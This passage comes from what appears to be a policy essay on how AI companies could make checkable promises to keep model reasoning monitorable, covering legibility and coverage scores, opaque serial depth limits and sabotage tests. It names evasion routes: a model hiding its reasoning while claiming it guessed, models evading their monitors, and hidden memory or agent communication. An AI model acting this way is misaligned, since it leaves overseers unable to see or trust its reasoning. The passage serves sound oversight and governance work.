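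A company could also publish good scores that revealed little. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) offered a legibility scale like the one Davies and Bearman recommend. A language model grades the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow. A separate coverage scale measures whether the reasoning contains every step a person would need to reach the answer. All five models they tested scored above 95 percent of the maximum on both scales.

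Davies and Bearman also considered coverage, which tied with legibility in their scoring. They chose legibility because it measures readability more directly. Astra's reasoning is brief, which is a reason to want both measures, because a few clear sentences can get the top legibility score even if they leave out what a monitor needs.

Coverage also has a loophole. On a multiple-choice question, the grader gives full marks if the model writes that it guessed at random, so a model could work out the answer silently and claim to have guessed. Emmons and colleagues recommend checking that such claims are rare. They also stress that the scores measure how a model normally reasons and can't replace tests of a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

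Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, partly so that companies can't tune their models to them. But this lets each company choose a test that makes its models look good and replace it when the results get worse. Requiring a company to run both the old test and the new one on at least one model would make such a switch visible.

### How a breach would show

The forms of promise differ in how easily a breach would show. The table separates rules about design from rules about training because outsiders would need different records to check each.

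| Promise | Can anyone define a breach? | Can an outsider see it? | Does it show before the model is finished? | How could a company comply in letter only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on depth | Yes, if the promise says what counts as readable | Yes, with the code | Yes, before training | By using hidden memory or communication that the limit leaves out |
| No training on reasoning text | Mostly, though its boundary with other text is unclear | Only with training records | Yes, but only once training has begun | By training the text around it |
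| Passing a test | Only if the promise fixes the tasks, method and pass mark | Yes, if the outsider can run the test | Usually not | By choosing easy tasks or a monitor it seldom uses |
| Publishing evidence | Yes, if the promise fixes what to report and when | A missing report, yes; a false one, only with access | Only if reports cover prototypes | By honestly reporting a steady decline |

Balesni asked whether companies could combine a promise about architecture with one about monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind proposed such a combination in a September 2026 essay, which Davies and Bearman summarize. Developers would keep transparent designs by default, and a developer that wanted to depart from written reasoning would have to show that its models were no harder to monitor. Disputes about the evidence would then mostly concern a prototype, while the company could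 still use its old design.

A company could promise today, for example, that no general-purpose model it trains, including those for internal use, will have more than twice the opaque serial depth of the largest Gemma 3 model. Measured with Google DeepMind's program, that limit would be 29,712 steps. The promise would count only written text as readable, apply to the highest loop setting, and forbid memory or communication between agents in any form that people can't read. The multiple of two is only an illustration, since leading models may already be deeper, but a company that knows its own models' depth could easily choose a suitable one.

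An evaluator would run the program on the code before each large training run. If the company planned to loop a model as deep as the largest Gemma three times, the result would be about 44,000 steps. The evaluator could then tell the company's rivals that the company was about to exceed the limit, without explaining how the design worked. At that point, the company would have spent almost nothing on the model.

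The depth limit would not reveal a gradual loss that came from greater capability. For that, the company could publish how long a problem each new model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and agree that an increase well above the past trend would trigger a sabotage test designed by someone else. The eightfold rise that the UK institute measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would have triggered it. OpenAI would still have had a finished model it wanted to sell, but it would have accepted the test's terms before it knew the result.
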